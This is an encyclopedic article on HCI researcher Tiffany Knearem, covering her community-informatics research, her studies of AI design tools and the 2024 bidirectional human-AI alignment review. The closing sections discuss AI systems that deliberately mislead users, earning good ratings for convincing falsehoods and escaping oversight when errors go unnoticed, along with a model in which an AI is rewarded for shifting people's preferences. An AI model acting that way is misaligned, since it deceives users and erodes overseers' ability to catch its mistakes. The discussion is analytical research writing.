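# Tiffany Knearem and her research on human-computer interaction and human-AI alignment

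## Education, career and doctoral research on community support

Tiffany Knearem is an American researcher in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computer systems and how to design them. She has also worked in user experience (UX) research, which studies what a product's users need and do, usually from inside a company. In artificial intelligence, she is mostly known for her work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend or value, without harmful side effects. In 2024 she was the second of 24 authors, after Hua Shen, on a review that proposed "bidirectional" alignment, which includes helping people to understand and criticise AI as well as fitting AI to people. She came to this subject fairly late, after a doctorate on volunteers, neighbours and Facebook groups, and her first paper with AI in its title appeared in 2023.

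### Career

Knearem earned bachelor's degrees in psychology and in East Asian languages and cultures from the University of Kansas in 2008. According to the vita in her dissertation, Knearem (2022), *Solidarity Not Charity! Empowering Local Communities for Disaster Relief During COVID-19*, she taught English outside Tokyo for a year, then worked in operations, project management and technical support at technology companies in the San Francisco Bay Area. In August 2017 she entered the PhD programme in information sciences and technology at Pennsylvania State University (Penn State), where her adviser was John M. Carroll, director of the university's Center for Human-Computer Interaction. Her college at Penn State gave her its Award for Excellence in Teaching Support in 2021, and her last internship as a student was at Google. She completed her dissertation in May 2022.

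She then became a UX researcher at Google, on the team behind Material Design, the company's shared set of components and rules for building interfaces. According to MBZUAI's profile page *Tiffany Knearem*, her work at Google covered how designers and developers collaborate and the role of AI in UX design, and she helped run an internal interest group on the UX of AI.

Knearem left Google some time between May 2024 and December 2025. In May 2024 she was still giving talks on Google's behalf at CHI, the main HCI conference. *Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2026), a workshop proposal she and ten co-authors released in December 2025, gives her affiliation as MBZUAI, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. Google Research's profile page *Tiffany Knearem* still introduced her as a UX researcher in October 2025, so either the page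 was out of date or she left only that autumn. The computer science bibliography dblp, on its page *Tiffany Knearem*, still listed her at Google in late February 2026, but that entry was certainly out of date by then. In January 2026 MBZUAI listed her as an Affiliated Assistant Professor of Human Computer Interaction and as the founder of TK Research, a consultancy for UX research, product management and foundational research in human-centred AI.

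### From older volunteers to pandemic relief

Knearem did her doctoral research in community informatics, the study of how local communities use information technology for their own purposes. On her Google Research profile, she says her PhD aimed to understand and enable "community innovation and peer-to-peer care".

The earliest papers are about older adults. In 2018 and 2019, with Xiying Wang as first author, the Penn State group studied how older people build and maintain their social circles, and what they called ordinary or everyday innovations. Knearem led two papers, in 2020 and 2021, about older adults who volunteer. The second, as dblp lists it, treats volunteering as "coproduction", a term from research on public services for when the people who would normally receive a service help to produce it. In the same years, she also wrote about craft communities, amateur brewers and a mobile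 scavenger hunt meant to draw residents into local life.

In her dissertation, Knearem asked how online groups had facilitated disaster relief in local communities in the United States during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Earlier work in crisis informatics, which examines how people use information technology in emergencies, had mostly studied hurricanes, wildfires and shootings, which end quickly. She cites an average length of 40 days for disasters between 1980 and 2019. She argued that a pandemic lasting well over a year would exhaust government programmes and charities, and that somebody would have to keep relief going locally. She concluded that online groups did so through mutual aid, which is help that community members organise for one another outside official services.

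Much of the argument relies on two concepts from Carroll's tradition of research. "Community collective efficacy" is a community's shared belief that it can get through a difficult situation. "Community resilience" is its capacity to do so, shown in what people accomplish. Knearem illustrates the difference with residents who began making protective equipment for local hospitals. They started because they believed their community could do it, which is efficacy, and the masks and gowns they delivered demonstrated resilience.

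Knearem's first pandemic study analyzed Facebook Groups and Google Drive, the two platforms that mutual aid groups used most. She used scenario-based claims analysis, which involves writing out a typical episode of use and listing what each design feature makes easier or harder for the user. Her scenarios covered someone offering aid, someone requesting it and a group administrator. She concluded that such platforms need request templates, some control over which requests people see, and user profiles that help members judge whether a stranger is genuine.

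### Care-mongering in an Austin Facebook group

"Care-mongering", a play on scaremongering, came into use early in the pandemic for organised acts of kindness among neighbours. In *Making Community Beliefs and Capacities Visible Through Care-mongering During COVID-19*, Knearem, Jo and colleagues (2022) asked what people in care-mongering groups did and how it might contribute to collective efficacy and resilience. They studied one public Facebook group in Austin, Texas, where case numbers stayed high throughout the study; earlier research had found that people gradually leave relief platforms once a disaster stabilises. The group opened on 14 March 2020 and had more than 5,000 members by 19 January 2021, when the researchers stopped collecting data.

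The team gathered 2,254 posts. One researcher read them all and kept those in which the writer addressed the wider community and expressed care for it. This excluded direct requests for aid, offers of aid, and general advice about the virus. That left 107 posts, just under 5 per cent of the total, with 761 comments. The researcher labelled these by the kind of care they contained, and the team discussed the labels until they agreed. They ended up with seven labels and grouped six of them into three types of activity. The seventh was expressions of faith in the community, which the team decided spanned the other six.

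One type was showing appreciation for helpers. A member thanked the volunteers who were sewing masks at home, who by her account worked 12 to 18 hours a day without pay and had made over 500 masks that week. Another member invited mask makers to show their work. The post drew more than 130 comments, and people traded advice on filter pockets and what to use when elastic ran out. Another type was supporting one another's needs. Members arranged drive-by birthday parties for children, cooked soup for homeless people and offered video calls to anyone alone at Thanksgiving. The remaining type was keeping up social life online, through virtual meet-ups and, in one case, an offer to teach members how to use video conferencing.

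Knearem and colleagues argue that making this work visible strengthens people's belief in their community and leads more of them to take part. Some threads fit that account well. When the soup organiser reported handing out 18 cups of chicken tortilla soup along with blankets and gloves, another member offered oatmeal, milk and help with the cooking. The evidence about belief is much weaker, because the researchers read people's posts but did not ask them, before or after they joined, what they thought their community could do. The link to collective efficacy therefore rests on older studies, most of them about community life in ordinary times. And because the team selected posts for their caring content, the study cannot show how common care was in the group compared with quarrels or unanswered requests. The researchers said they wanted to describe one group's practices closely, not measure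 trends.

They also proposed design changes for such groups. Because thank-you posts soon move down a news feed, they suggested a permanent thank-you board and a "picture book" of completed projects with details on joining the next one. They also suggested always-open virtual rooms named after local places, and tags for the safety precautions at in-person events.

### Interviews with mutual aid administrators

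Knearem, Jo and colleagues published the larger study in 2024 as a journal article, *Solidarity not Charity! Empowering Local Communities for Disaster Relief during COVID-19*. The dissertation has the same title, and its fourth chapter, an earlier manuscript of the article, describes the method in detail.

Between January and March 2021, the team interviewed 17 administrators, 13 women and four men, from 13 online groups across the United States. They found most of them through Mutual Aid Hub, a public directory that then listed 851 groups in all 50 states. They approached only active groups, those with more than five posts a day or at least weekly website updates. They sent 25 invitations, received 15 replies and found two more participants through referrals. The interviews took place by phone or video and lasted 45 to 90 minutes. Three researchers coded the transcripts and grouped the 35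 resulting codes into nine themes, six of which the manuscript uses.

Sixteen of the 17 had started their groups when lockdowns began in March 2020, and generally expected to need the groups only briefly. The first need was food, which all of them mentioned. One administrator regularly asked members to take bananas to a diabetic woman who needed the potassium, a request too small for the food bank's delivery driver. Eight complained that matching volunteers to deliveries one at a time took too long, and some of them began signing up drivers in advance. Members of one group handed out over 20,000 hand-sewn masks and handled more than $45,000 in donations.

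The researchers call much of this help generalised exchange, in which people give without expecting anything back from the person they helped, and may later receive something from someone else. They found it in all 13 groups. A woman who had raised a rental deposit through one of them felt bad about asking for money and looked for parents who could use her baby things. "Most people in our group who ask for support, also give support," another administrator said. One administrator pinned a rule to the top of her group's page: "We're not here to decide who deserves help and who doesn't." Knearem contrasts this exchange with time banks, where members earn and spend credits for hours of help, and with charities that check a person's income first.

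As requests increased, administrators noticed that many had little to do with the virus. Hunger was a long-standing problem in all 13 communities, access to everyday household goods in 12, and housing in 11. Groups responded by setting up lasting services such as community fridges, free shops and weekly grocery bags. A shorter paper on food, based on the same interviews, describes one group whose members ended up running more than 30 small street pantries. In another group, an administrator overwhelmed by food requests thought of starting a local pantry. The members who took on the project later expanded the plan to include foods such as maize flour and jasmine rice, which their community needed and local food banks did not provide.

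Administrators from 12 of the groups also described political education or campaigning. In one town, a member used the group to press for a public hearing on police reform, and the police had received body cameras the week before the interview. Elsewhere, members protested a mass eviction from trailer parks, which they failed to stop but got people talking about.

From these findings, the team built a "Mutual Aid Hierarchy of Community Needs", modeled on the psychologist Abraham Maslow's ranking of individual needs. Groups first deal with immediate needs, then set up long-term support for chronic ones, and only after managing both do they try to change the social systems that produce them. Several interviews support this sequence. One administrator said his group could move on to political education because it had sorted out the logistics of common requests, and another, in an area with a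 long history of poverty, regretted that hers could not yet do so. But at least one group fits the sequence less neatly, because it had seen itself as activist from early on and wanted to distinguish itself from groups that existed only because of COVID. The researchers also interviewed people only once, about a year in, so the order of events depends on memory.

The team interviewed only administrators of mutual aid groups because it did not want to recruit vulnerable people who relied on the groups for help. That decision is defensible, but it means the claim that mutual aid spares people the stigma of welfare comes from those who ran the groups. The sample also excluded groups that had folded within the year, and the study did not compare mutual aid with charities or government schemes in the same towns. Knearem states in the dissertation that she favours community-based approaches and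 took part in mutual aid herself in State College, Pennsylvania. The interviews are most convincing about what the groups did and how one-off favours grew into regular programmes, because administrators could give specific details.

### What the studies assume about users

In the pandemic studies, Knearem assumes that people with no technical training can use technology in ways its makers never planned, which HCI researchers call appropriation. The groups ran relief operations with Facebook posts, pinned threads, online forms and shared spreadsheets, and wrote their own rules for using them. They built no software of their own. Knearem thinks familiarity helped, since many people already had accounts and the pandemic left no time to develop anything new. She also thinks people in need are often the best experts on their own situation.

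This research was about communities and the platforms they used. It was not early work on AI alignment, because the researchers were not trying to shape or assess the behaviour of an AI system. The only algorithm that comes up is the one that ranks posts in Facebook's feed, which users could not change. Members could agree on a template for requests, but Facebook decided which requests others saw. Requests without comments tended to drop down the feed, so people learned to comment on a neighbour's post to push it back up. Members would also have needed someone else to build the thank-you board and the picture book. People without internet access had even less say. At one homeless encampment, the few residents with smartphones posted requests for tents and cots on behalf of the rest.

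## Studies of how designers and social media users work with AI, 2023 to 2025

At Google, Knearem studied the designers, developers and product managers who make software. They have more influence over their tools than the mutual aid administrators, who could not change Facebook's software. Between 2023 and 2025, she and various colleagues published four papers about design tools, three of them about AI. She also returned to studying ordinary social media users, in a fifth paper about how they deal with an algorithm they cannot change.

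### What UX professionals expected in 2023

Knearem, Khwaja and three co-authors surveyed UX professionals in industry for *Exploring the future of design tooling* (2023), when AI features were still new in design software. They asked how these professionals saw AI assistance in their tools, what worried them about accepting it, and which parts of their work might suit it.

The respondents were positive overall. They wanted a creative partner to try out ideas with and an assistant to take over mundane tasks, but they worried about bias and whether they could trust the results. Knearem and Khwaja cautioned against building tools that did not address those concerns.

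A designer can ignore nine bad ideas from a creative partner if the tenth is good, but an assistant that makes mistakes in tedious work saves little time, because somebody has to check everything it does. The later studies of design tools suggest that AI was much closer to being a useful creative partner than a reliable assistant for tedious work.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2023) found similar attitudes when they interviewed 20 UX designers from startups and large companies. Experienced designers saw generative AI as an aid and were confident in their own originality and empathy. Both studies collected opinions early, so some answers were predictions about tools that people had barely used.

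### Relay and design handoff

In design handoff, a designer gives a finished interface design to a developer to build. Decisions often get lost at this stage. For instance, a drawing of a news card may show a two-line headline and leave the developer to guess how to handle a five-line one. Feng, Li and Zhang (2023) surveyed 114 practitioners in *Understanding Collaborative Practices and Tools of Professional UX Practitioners in Software Organizations* and found that handoff remained a problem even though teams were collaborating more.

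*Relay* (2023), a three-page paper by James Lin, Knearem and Giesing, described a system meant to preserve the designer's intent. The system converts a design file into a UI model, a structured description of an interface's parts that other software can process. They believed it was the first system in the academic literature to generate such a model from the files of an existing design tool.

Relay was also a Google product. Material Design (2022) announced a trial version in October 2022, and Android Developers, Google's documentation site, explains the procedure:

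1. The designer selects a component in Figma, a popular interface design program, and adds notes on its layout, styling, changeable content and response to users.
2. A plugin bundles all this into a "UI Package", which the designer shares with the developer.
3. The developer imports the package into Android Studio, Google's program for writing Android apps, where another plugin turns it into working interface code.
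4. The developer connects that code to the app's data.

The two sides can update and exchange the package as the design changes. In Microsoft's *Pass the design baton with Relay* (2023), an engineer who had tested the trial version over the winter holidays encouraged other developers to try it and send feedback.

Relay relied on designers' own notes and did not have an AI model guess what they meant. This made the result predictable, but a decision the designer never wrote down could still get lost. The paper shows that software can carry out the translation. Finding out whether teams lose fewer decisions that way would require comparing projects with and without Relay.

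Handoff may also be a less distinct stage than the term suggests. Clara Kliman-Silver, who worked with Knearem on the 2023 survey, later helped to analyse the saved history of 102 Figma files from a multinational technology company. According to Google Research's page *Clara Kliman-Silver*, the team found that feedback repeatedly sent designs back to the ideas stage. This supports using a package that both sides keep updating, as in Relay, rather than a one-time delivery. *From Figma to Front End* (2026), an article in the trade magazine UXmatters, similarly recommends a continuous feedback loop between designer and developer, but still warns of costly rework when handoff goes badly.

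### Checking designs against a company's rules

Many large companies have their own design system, like Google's Material Design. UI linting means checking an interface design for violations of such a system's rules, and is named after the "linters" that programmers use to find suspect code. Linting a design by hand is slow and dull, so it seems like an ideal job for the assistant that UX professionals had asked for.

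In *AI is Not Enough* (2024), Lu, Knearem and colleagues reported a case study of trying to automate UI linting, which is checking interface designs for errors. They built prototypes with UX designers, examined where existing AI models fell short, and identified what designers most needed from a linter. They then designed a pipeline that combined heuristics (fixed rules written in advance) with a large language model.

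A breach listed by *UIS-Hunter*, another tool for finding Material Design violations, helps to show why someone would combine the two. The breach is a confirmation dialog with only one button, which leaves a user who opened it by accident no way to decline. The example is an illustration and does not come from the study by Lu and colleagues, but a hybrid linter could handle it like this:

1. Ordinary software reads the design file and lists the elements in the dialog, including its text and buttons.
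2. A language model reads the text and judges whether the dialog is asking for confirmation. "Delete this album?" is a request for confirmation, while "Your album has been saved" is a notice and needs only one button.
3. If the dialog asks for confirmation, a fixed rule counts the buttons and reports a breach if there are fewer than two.
4. The language model explains the problem and suggests a label for the missing button.

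Rules alone would work poorly for the second step, because people can phrase a request in many ways. A language model alone might miscount the buttons or give the same design different results on different days, and designers would gain little from a linter they had to double-check. Fixed rules always give the same design the same result. Lu and colleagues concluded that AI by itself was not sufficient for practical adoption, and their choice of a hybrid suggests that consistency was a large part of the reason.

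*DesignRepair* (2024), a paper by other researchers, presents a similar system that stores Material Design's guidelines in a knowledge base, examines both the code and the finished page, and has a language model repair the code using the relevant guidelines.

Lu and colleagues' findings about the models themselves are now out of date. In July 2024, *UICrit* (2024) reported that language models did not match human evaluators of interfaces, although using 3,059 critiques from seven experienced designers improved the models' feedback by 55 per cent. Two years later, two researchers at Louisiana State University (LSU) gave a language model the code behind app screens and asked it for usability problems. It found more than twice as many as human reviewers did, according to Hahne (2026) in *Can AI Spot Problems with Apps’ User Interface Design Better than Users?*. LSU reported that a plain request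 worked better than detailed instructions, and that the tool sometimes warned about risks that developers considered trivial. The model was GPT-4o, from 2024, so newer ones would probably do better.

That result casts more doubt on the paper's title than on its design, because finding many plausible problems is a different task from enforcing one company's rules consistently. For a rule with a definite answer, a few lines of code remain cheaper and more consistent than a language model, however good the model gets.

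### A week with a generative UI tool

Generative UI is the use of generative AI to produce interface designs from input such as a description, sketch or screenshot. *The GenUI Study* (Chen, Knearem and Li, 2025), the most detailed of the design studies, examined how people in different jobs would use such a tool, what it could do for them and where it fell short.

The researchers recruited 37 people at the large North American software company where they worked. Almost two thirds of the participants used language models every day, but only seven had ever tried generative UI, and none had made it an integral part of a project. After consulting three experts on suitable tasks, the researchers gave everyone the same unnamed commercial tool and the same imaginary project, a mobile app for "mindful micro-activities" during the day. Each participant worked alone on a task from their own profession.

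| Role | People | Task | A use they reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| UX designers | 11 | A five-screen prototype introducing a new feature | Laying out many possibilities early |
| Product managers | 7 | A requirements document for a new feature | Making written requirements less ambiguous |
| Software engineers | 12 | A basic web version of the app, with no designer | Seeing an idea before committing to code |
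| UX researchers | 7 | A plan for a user study | Working out research questions from mock-ups |

Between September and November 2024, participants spent at least two hours on the task over a week, in their own time, and kept a daily journal. Each then gave an interview of 30 to 45 minutes. Chen labelled the journal entries and interview notes by topic. Knearem reviewed the labels and discussed disagreements with him, and they grouped the labels into themes together.

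Most participants began by having the tool generate several screens from one prompt. Many regretted it because the result was overwhelming or full of features they had not asked for. About a third preferred to build one screen at a time.

The main benefit was a quick first draft. One engineer said the tool had produced a front end for a whole app, and that styling it would previously have taken a long time. A product manager looking at the first screens thought of an app idea that probably would not have come from writing the requirements document alone. The tool also helped test wording. The same product manager put "modern" in a prompt, got a very clean-looking app that was not at all what they had in mind, and decided not to use the word with the team.

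People outside design also liked being able to work without waiting for a designer. One UX researcher made all the screens for their study without help, and one designer thought such tools should serve leadership and engineers first and "designers last". But several participants said the tool could not replace designers, and the researchers noted that colleagues without design training might rely too much on flawed output.

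Participants had trouble when they wanted something specific. One UX researcher found the tool helpful when she had no clear idea of what she wanted, but much less helpful once she did. A designer asked it to remove some items from a three-by-three grid, and it left gaps where they had been. Menus changed from one screen to the next. A product manager spent a long time prompting the tool to put a camera icon next to a profile picture before realising they could drag it there. Participants often gave up on editing and started again.

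Chen and colleagues sum this up as a good first draft with a "tough last mile". They identify seven gaps, and the participants' requests suggest how to fill them. Participants wanted the tool to ask questions when a prompt was vague, retain information about the project, and let them edit individual elements by hand. They also wanted to supply sketches, flow diagrams or whole requirements documents, and to move work easily to and from Figma or their code. Most of all, they wanted the tool to follow their company's design system, because otherwise few could use the output for more than a concept. Accessibility for people with disabilities was another frequent concern.

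Some participants also doubted the value of a polished first draft. One engineer found it harder to throw screens away and explore when they looked nearly finished. Several designers preferred rough layouts early in a project.

The researchers acknowledge that they tested only one tool and that everyone worked alone. The participants also had no real customers and no existing product to fit the design into, so the study probably understates how hard it would be to finish a design at work. Nobody timed the same task with and without the tool, so the reported time savings are the participants' impressions. One designer said she could draw a screen in Figma faster than the tool could produce it from her sketch.

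The tools have since improved. *SpecifyUI* (2025) describes language models that turn text or images into prototypes and executable code, and commercial products such as Google's Stitch that let users revise the results with further prompts. By March 2026, Irmak had described platforms that generate user interfaces from a prompt without any coding, in *Design and Development of a Framework for Evaluating AI-Generated User Interfaces* (2026), but reported that these interfaces frequently break accessibility guidelines and have inconsistencies that make them harder to use. Smashing Magazine's *The UX Designer’s Nightmare* (2026) complains that employers increasingly want "production-ready" work from designers themselves. If so, turning a design into a finished product takes less work than in 2024, but that work more often falls to designers.

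### A baby food hashtag on Xiaohongshu

Xiaohongshu, or RedNote, is a Chinese social media platform where a recommendation algorithm largely decides who sees a post. A woman who posts a photo of her outfit cannot choose to show it only to other women. In early 2023, many women began adding the hashtag for "baby supplemental food" to unrelated posts, reasoning that the algorithm would treat the posts as parenting content and show them to few men.

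The China Project's *To fend off creepy guys online* (2023) quotes one user's estimate that the hashtag had cut unwanted advances in her conversations by nearly 80 per cent. Her impression explains why the idea caught on.

In *Hashtag Re-Appropriation for Audience Control on Recommendation-Driven Social Media Xiaohongshu (rednote)* (2025), Wan, Tong, Knearem and three colleagues studied how people used a baby food hashtag to control who saw their posts, why they did so and how others reacted. They collected about 5,800 posts and interviewed 24 users. Of the posts with the hashtag, 84.8 per cent were not about baby food. The paper received an honourable mention at CHI 2025.

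The researchers call this re-appropriation. Knearem had seen something similar in the mutual aid groups, where members commented on a neighbour's request to push it back up the feed. In both cases, people worked out roughly how an algorithm responded to them and gave it input that would produce the result they wanted. The women on Xiaohongshu went further by supplying a label they knew to be false.

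*#Baby Supplementary Food as Cyber Shield*, by Liang, Zhang and Ye, examined 1,513 non-commercial posts and also describes the hashtag as a way to avoid male attention. *Girlhood Feminism as Soft Resistance* (2025) adds that the hashtag developed its own style. Food was the most common subject in that study's sample, with 690 posts, but the writers were often sharing their own meals and calling themselves "this baby". So women used the hashtag partly to filter out men and partly to recognise and talk to one another.

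It is harder to tell how well the filter worked, because only the company can see how many men it turned away. Posts and interviews can show what people did and what they believed about the algorithm. Wan and Tong also found that the tactic weakened as it spread. That is to be expected, because a hashtag full of outfits and holiday photographs gives an algorithm less reason to associate it with parents. Parents looking for advice on baby food also have to search through thousands of unrelated posts. The problem the women were trying to solve persists, and *Making Sense of Audience Change* (2026) examines how Xiaohongshu users explain a growing male audience.

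### Getting an intention across to software

The five papers are not presented as a series, and any common thread is a matter of interpretation. The most convincing one is that people generally knew what they wanted from a system but had trouble communicating it. Relay's designers had made decisions that a drawing did not convey. Companies had written down their design rules, but language models did not apply them reliably. Participants in the GenUI study found that the tool's output did not match what they meant by "modern", and the women on Xiaohongshu had no setting for the audience they wanted. The 2023 survey fits less well because it asked about general attitudes, though its respondents' worry about trust is related.

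The studies differ most in what people could do about the problem. Designers at a large technology company could tell its researchers what was wrong, and Chen and colleagues were already developing new tools in response. Xiaohongshu's users had no such access, so they adapted to the algorithm and worked around it, which had some downsides for parents.

The Xiaohongshu study provides the best evidence of what people do when an AI system does not give them what they want, because the women were already using the hashtag in their own lives before any researcher asked them about it. The GenUI participants spent a few hours on an imaginary app, and the survey respondents gave opinions about features that had only just appeared.

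## The 2024 review that proposed bidirectional human-AI alignment

Knearem was at Google when she joined the project that made her known in AI alignment. Her only firm link to it is Frank Bentley, a Google researcher who worked on her design-tool papers and advised the project. Three of the other authors also worked at Google or Google DeepMind. Half of the 24 authors were at the University of Michigan, including Hua Shen, who started and led the project. Knearem may have heard about it from Bentley or another colleague, and she may have joined because the subject was close to her own research, in which people often struggled to get AI tools to do what they meant.

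The group released its review in June 2024. Its members complained that researchers used "alignment" without agreeing on what it meant, and they wanted to learn how different fields used the term and what those fields had neglected.

### What Knearem did

According to the review's contribution statement, Knearem led the HCI team, while Reshmi Ghosh of Microsoft led a team from machine learning and natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Knearem ran her team's weekly meetings, filtered papers, helped design the set of labels used to sort them, and labeled some of them. She also contributed ideas for the framework and future research, and helped write the parts on critical thinking about AI and on AI's impact on people.

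Shen coded every paper and proposed the first version of the framework, which the others revised, so the idea of two directions probably came from Shen. Knearem's influence is easier to see in the half of the review that deals with people.

### How the team chose and coded the papers

The researchers began with 34,213 publications from January 2019 to January 2024, nearly all from leading conferences in HCI, NLP and machine learning. They searched titles and abstracts for keywords and kept 2,136. From these they chose 411 that could help answer at least one of six questions, such as how to put human values into a form that developers can use. Shen and one of 12 colleagues read each paper and labelled the relevant passages, and the team built its framework from the labels.

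The keyword step would be hard to repeat. The authors say a paper needed to match only one keyword, but their list includes "model" and "user", which appear in a large share of abstracts at these conferences, so they presumably required some combination of words.

Once the framework was finished, two authors independently marked which of its parts each paper dealt with. They agreed 78 per cent of the time, a figure that does not correct for chance agreement. Two people who each ticked a box at random for one paper in ten would agree 82 per cent of the time, mostly because both had left the box empty. The coders were not ticking at random, but the figure alone does not show that another team would sort the papers the same way.

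The team concentrated on language models and excluded research on voice assistants, physical robots, games, accessibility, and art and design tasks. The last exclusion might have ruled out some of Knearem's own studies of design tools.

### The two directions in one example

The authors define "aligning AI to humans" as "integrating human specifications to train, steer, and customize AI". They define "aligning humans to AI" as "investigating human cognitive and behavioral adaptation to AI", which is meant to help people and society understand, criticise, work with and adapt to AI. Each direction has two research questions. An AI writing assistant for staff who answer customer complaints can illustrate all four, though this example is not from the review.

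The first question is which human values matter to AI alignment, and how people specify them. People can do so explicitly, by writing principles, rating outputs or explaining what they want in conversation. They also do so implicitly, for instance by discarding options. Developers can also simulate feedback with a program that stands in for people. In the example, the company tells the assistant to be honest and polite, and the staff reveal another preference by deleting its long apologies. Honesty and politeness can conflict, because honesty may require telling a customer that the complaint is unjustified.

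Developers can build such values into a system through the training data, the training method or, when someone is already using the system, prompts. They can aim at values most people share or customise the system for a group or a single person. In the letter example, the developer might train a general model on people's ratings of letters, the company might train it further on its best past replies, and each employee might set the tone with a prompt. Somebody then has to check whether the letters are good, by reading them or with an automatic test.

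The second direction starts with how people learn to perceive, explain and criticise AI. An employee might find that the assistant writes clearly but sometimes invents a refund policy, so she learns to trust its grammar but check its facts. The authors call this recalibration, meaning that people adjust their trust to the system's record. The company could also audit the letters to see, for example, whether customers with foreign names get colder replies.

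The remaining question is how people and society change their behaviour in response to AI. It covers ways of working with AI (as an assistant, a partner or a tutor), its effects on areas such as creativity, jobs and education, and society's reactions, including regulation. The complaints staff may answer more letters a day but get less practice at writing difficult ones. Their letters may start to sound alike, and customers may stop believing the apologies.

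Such changes affect what people need from the next version of the assistant. The authors cite Li and others, who found that AI help changed how people wrote, how they saw their writing and how well they wrote, and that these changes created new requirements for writing assistants. An employee who now checks letters more often than she writes them might want the assistant to link each promise to the company's policy. That request is a new human specification, so it belongs to the first direction. The authors call alignment "bidirectional" because of this kind of exchange, and they think researchers have mostly treated alignment as static.

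### Gaps and future challenges

The team counted how many papers dealt with each part of the framework. In the first direction, most research on specifying values relied on explicit feedback, and researchers used automatic evaluation far more than human evaluation. They also paid little attention to adjusting AI during use.

The team found four gaps in the second direction:

- **AI literacy.** Researchers often studied how to explain a particular AI decision, but seldom how to teach people the general skills they need to use and criticise AI.
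- **Auditing.** Work on checking AI systems against ethical values was incomplete.
- **AI as capable as its users.** Most studies of collaboration cast AI as an assistant that was less capable than the person using it.
- **Effects on society.** Researchers had not fully explored how AI changes relationships, behaviour and institutions, or how society responds.

Some of these gaps may be smaller than they look. Researchers in education also study AI literacy, and sociologists and economists study AI's effects on society, but they mostly publish outside the conferences the team searched. The authors acknowledge that they and the papers they surveyed come mainly from computing. Their counts are therefore better evidence of gaps in computer science than in research as a whole.

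The review also found that NLP and machine learning researchers mostly collect ratings, rankings and text, and use them as training data. HCI researchers work with a wider range of signals, such as sketches and location, and analyse them to understand people. This finding depends less on other disciplines because the team searched the fields it compares. Each field could learn from the other. Participants in Knearem's later generative UI study ran into the same limit on inputs when they wanted to give the tool sketches.

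The authors set out three challenges for the future, from the nearest to the most distant, and each has a task for both directions.

They call the most immediate challenge the "specification game", which means working out what people value and stating it precisely enough for an AI system. The similar term "specification gaming" usually refers to an AI system exploiting a loophole in its instructions. They suggest democratic methods of combining different people's values on the AI side, and interfaces that draw out values people struggle to put into words on the human side.

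"Dynamic co-evolution" is about keeping AI aligned as people, society and AI change. Developers would have to keep updating their systems, and people would need ways to check AI's work and learn from it. The authors wrote that current AI systems "lag behind humans in many tasks", which is now dated, especially for mathematics and programming. They expected people to need help checking work beyond their own abilities as AI advanced, and that is already a practical problem.

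The longest-term challenge, "safeguarding co-adaptation", concerns AI systems that take harmful steps on the way to a goal. The authors want developers to break such goals down into actions that people can understand and stop. They also want people to practise supervising AI in simulations and to have monitoring tools that alert them when a system behaves unusually.

### The 2025 position paper

The work appeared in December 2025 in the position paper track at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. *Position* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025) lists 21 of the original 24 authors, with Knearem still second. It keeps the framework and the review of more than 400 papers but leads with the argument that researchers should define "alignment" explicitly and account for how people and AI change each other. It emphasises gaps in designing for long-term interaction, in modelling human values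 and in mutual understanding. It also changes a preposition in the name of the second direction, which becomes "aligning humans with AI".

*Human-AI Alignment*, a tutorial by Shen, Gordon and colleagues (2025) at the same conference, keeps much the same structure. It divides the four questions into 11 narrower ones and 27 "dimensions", and lists the same three challenges. Knearem was not one of the presenters.

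### Does it ask people to conform to machines?

Most of what the authors put under the heading of aligning humans with AI is quite different from training people to suit a machine, and includes criticising AI, auditing it, regulating it and deciding not to use it. "With" is therefore a better word than "to", which suggests that kind of training. Even recalibration only changes people's beliefs about how reliable a system is, and the employee who learns to check the assistant's refund policies keeps her own values. Knearem helped write the part on critical thinking, where much of this material appears.

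But the authors use "adaptation" for both something to study and something to encourage, and they give no test for telling good adaptation from bad. If all the complaints staff begin to write like the assistant, they have adapted, but whether that is a success depends on what they and their customers want. The women who used the baby food hashtag on Xiaohongshu had also adapted, with the kind of skill the framework is meant to support. A researcher could record their tactic under the framework's fourth question without concluding that the platform should change.

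### Is it still alignment?

HCI researchers were studying explanations, trust and user satisfaction long before they called any of it alignment. Eric Gilbert of the University of Michigan, who gave the team feedback, went further and claimed in the title of a 2024 paper that alignment, "the sensible kind anyway", is just human-centred computing.

The authors argue persuasively for the broader meaning of alignment, on the grounds that some failures appear only when people use a system. They cite a study by Shen and Huang in which explanations that AI developers considered effective did not help people find an AI system's errors. A plan that uses human oversight to keep AI safe depends partly on whether the overseers can see what is wrong. Specifying values also depends on people, since a developer who offers users only a thumbs-up button will learn little about what they want.

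The review is less persuasive about the outer parts of the framework. AI tutors for programming or public speaking may be useful, but a good tutor is not proof that an AI system does what people intend, and a bad one may just be a poor teacher. The broad definition could also make progress look better than it is. Suppose a company's assistant keeps inventing refund policies while its staff become very good at catching them. That is progress only in the second direction, and calling the whole arrangement "better aligned" would hide that the assistant still makes things up. The framework is most useful when researchers report the two directions separately.

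### When a system misleads its users

The authors recognise that advanced AI may deliberately mislead people. They propose ways for people to halt or redirect a system, and they want researchers to compare its output with its internal activity, much as a polygraph compares a person's answers with bodily signals. The polygraph is a poor comparison because psychologists widely doubt that it can detect lies. The authors chose to analyse the outputs of AI models and left out research on the models' internal representations, so the review gives little idea of how well such a test would work. The team did not test any of these proposals, which are suggestions for future research.

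A misleading system would cause problems in both directions of alignment. Developers train AI partly on people's ratings, so an assistant that makes a false claim sound convincing may get a good rating and learn to do it again. The people it fooled would also think it was reliable and check it less. To recalibrate their trust, they would need an accurate record of its mistakes, but the record would omit any that nobody noticed. Staff would need an independent source to check it against, such as the company's written policy or an auditor who does not rely on the assistant.

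An AI system's influence on people can be a problem even when its output contains nothing false. In their tutorial, Shen and colleagues list "subjects", people who are open to persuasion, bias and manipulation, among the roles people have in alignment. They also present Micah Carroll and others' mathematical model of changing preferences. In simpler models, a fixed rule determines the reward for each action an AI system takes. In Carroll's model, the reward also depends on θ (theta), which stands for everything about a person that affects how they judge an action, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ.

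Suppose an employee who likes plain writing would at first rate a plain assistant 7 out of 10 and a flowery one 2. After six months of using the flowery assistant, she has got used to it and rates it 8, while she would still give the plain one 7. Which assistant is better now depends on whether developers use her earlier or later ratings. If they reward the system for her later ratings, they can end up rewarding it for changing her taste.

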